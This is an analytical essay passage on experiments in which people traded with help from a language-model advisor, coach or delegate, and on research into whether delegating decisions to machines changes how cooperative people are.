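In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play this trading game in groups of three, with a model available to help. Each of the 81 groups played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help, and on every turn a player could use the help or act alone.

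| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Recommends a move, which the player can change | Comments on a move that the player has drafted | Makes the move, which the player can't veto |
| Share of players who would prefer it in another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group surplus compared with people who had no help | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

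The remaining 21% of players wanted no help. The surplus figures are percentage points of the maximum surplus, and groups without help achieved 53.7% of that maximum.

All three kinds of help used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts that Zhu and colleagues had developed for the game. In simulations where it played all three positions, the model achieved 59.5%. Zhu and colleagues call this superhuman, which is a strong word for a lead of about six points in one game. Qian and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people when given simpler prompts, mostly proposing to swap one chip for one. Better prompts therefore seem to have improved its bargaining.

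The evidence that access to a delegate beats having no help is only suggestive. The gain of 8.4 points has a p-value of 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The people without help were the participants in Qian's earlier experiment, not a group that Zhu and colleagues assigned at random. Comparing the three kinds of help with each other is safer because the same people played with all of them. But someone who saw the delegate's bold offers in her first game might have copied them in the next two.

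Players weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the advisor, though Zhu and colleagues describe its popularity as a mismatch between preference and performance. The average bonus was $4.50, which implies that access to the delegate was worth roughly 60 cents more per game than access to the advisor. Someone could reasonably give up that much to stay in control. One participant praised the advisor for its help when the game got complicated and added that she still had "full control". Players also had only one game to judge each kind of help, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately hadn't told them how good the model was.

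It is harder to judge how much the saved effort is worth. People who preferred some form of AI help reported 25% more mental effort than those who wanted none, so they may have wanted help because they found the game hard. But if saving effort had been their main concern, more of them would probably have chosen the delegate, which does all the work.

Zhu and colleagues hid the use of AI from the other players, so Schelling's commitment effect can't explain the delegate's results, and nobody could have excused a greedy offer by blaming the model. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the model's offers, but the results may not hold when people know they are trading with software. They might distrust a complicated offer they would have accepted from a person.

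### Who gained from the delegate

The benefit may have gone partly to players who never used the delegate for an offer. People in groups without AI each earned 17.9% of their group's maximum surplus. When a delegate was available, players who used it for at least one offer earned 20.1%, and those who didn't earned 21.8%.

Zhu and colleagues used these figures to divide the average gain of 2.8 points per player. The averages imply that about 65% of players were users:

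- *Users.* They gained 2.2 points each, which contributes 65% of 2.2, or 1.4 points.
- *Non-users.* They gained 3.9 points each, which contributes 35% of 3.9, also 1.4 points.

About half of the gain therefore went to users and half to everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the delegate acting as a "market maker". It proposed larger swaps than people usually did, and the players who accepted them gained more than they did from offers people made on their own. If they are right, this differs from strategic delegation in Schelling's theory, where the delegate's principal gains at the other side's expense.

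But this calculation only shows who received the gain, and doesn't show what caused it. Users also receive offers from other users' delegates, so part of the users' half may be a spillover too. Non-users chose to play by themselves, perhaps because they were good at the game. In a later version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues leave out the split and warn about this self-selection.

The results with the advisor support their warning. Players in the advisor games accepted a similar number of valuable AI-generated offers, so people who didn't use the advisor should have benefited too. Instead, they earned 1.7 points less than people in groups without AI, although neither this difference nor the gain for people who didn't use the delegate was significant after correction.

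The advisor and the delegate used the same model but produced different results. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people filtered out the model's best ideas. Players changed 29% of the offers that the advisor recommended, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only about 30% of players with the coach changed their draft after reading its comments. They almost never reconsidered whether to accept an offer, even when the coach disagreed with them.

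This filter probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Players asked the advisor for help with 55% of their offers and left 71% of its recommendations unchanged, so about 39% of all offers came straight from the model, compared with 49% with the delegate. If the gain rose in proportion to the number of such offers, the advisor would have added nearly 7 points instead of 0.6. For the filter to account for the difference, players would have had to reject or spoil the most valuable recommendations in particular.

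Time pressure may have contributed. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took more than 10 of them to respond. Players using the advisor or coach then had to read the response and decide what to do.

The models that Pan and colleagues tested earned more when a simulated user stayed involved, except in games where the parties traded different items, as they do in the chip game.

### How instructing a delegate changes people

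All these comparisons assume that the principal's preferences stay the same whether or not she delegates. But people may choose differently when they write instructions in advance, as de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*.

*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes computerised experiments with autonomous vehicles in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma. A social dilemma is like a prisoner's dilemma but can involve many people. For example, a driver might save a minute by never letting other cars merge, but if nobody lets others merge, traffic slows for everyone.

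People cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove themselves. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* proposes that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less salient. A driver stuck at a junction feels the lost minute, while a person choosing a setting at home has more reason to think about how everyone should drive. De Melo and colleagues also found that past experience affected how people programmed their machines, and they report evidence that the effect of programming extends beyond vehicles.

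If this explanation is right, a person who wrote down her own moves beforehand should also become more cooperative, even without software. The comparison between programming and driving therefore combines two changes, acting through a machine and deciding ahead of time. It is still useful for studying the principal, because a program that only carries out her choices adds no bargaining skill of its own, so any change in behaviour has to come from her.

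In a social dilemma, unlike a negotiation, nobody makes an offer that another person can refuse. But other work suggests the same conclusion. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch published a paper in 2017 on increasing fairness by delegating decisions to autonomous agents, and *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) extends the finding to groups that must cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

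Something similar could happen in a sale. Suppose a seller would ask for 76 in person, but decides on an even split, at a price of 70, when she writes her model's instructions the night before. The model asks for 70, as instructed. An experimenter who compared the two prices would find that she lost 6 by delegating and might conclude that the model bargained too softly. The comparison in *Agentic Interactions* between people who delegated and people who bargained in person has the same problem, because writing instructions for both roles might by itself have made participants think more about the other side.

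The 6 isn't an agency cost, because the model did what she asked. Whether it is a distortion depends on which of her two preferences is the right benchmark. If she is still happy with the even split a week later, then bargaining in person would arguably have distorted the price.

However, delegation can make people more selfish, as it did when dictator game players hired human agents in the experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber. In *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch told the U.S. Army that the results surprised his team because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect AI representatives to make people more selfish too.

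The type of instruction could explain the conflict. A dictator can hire an agent who is likely to be greedy without asking him to be, so she can tell herself that the unfair split was his decision. Someone who programs a vehicle has to choose the selfish option explicitly, which makes it harder to avoid responsibility.

Language models allow both kinds of delegation. A seller who sets a minimum price and a schedule of concessions is close to programming a vehicle, and might become fairer as she writes them. One who types "get me the best deal you can" is closer to hiring an agent, because she lets the model decide how hard to bargain, and she might become more selfish. This explanation is speculative, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open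 question.
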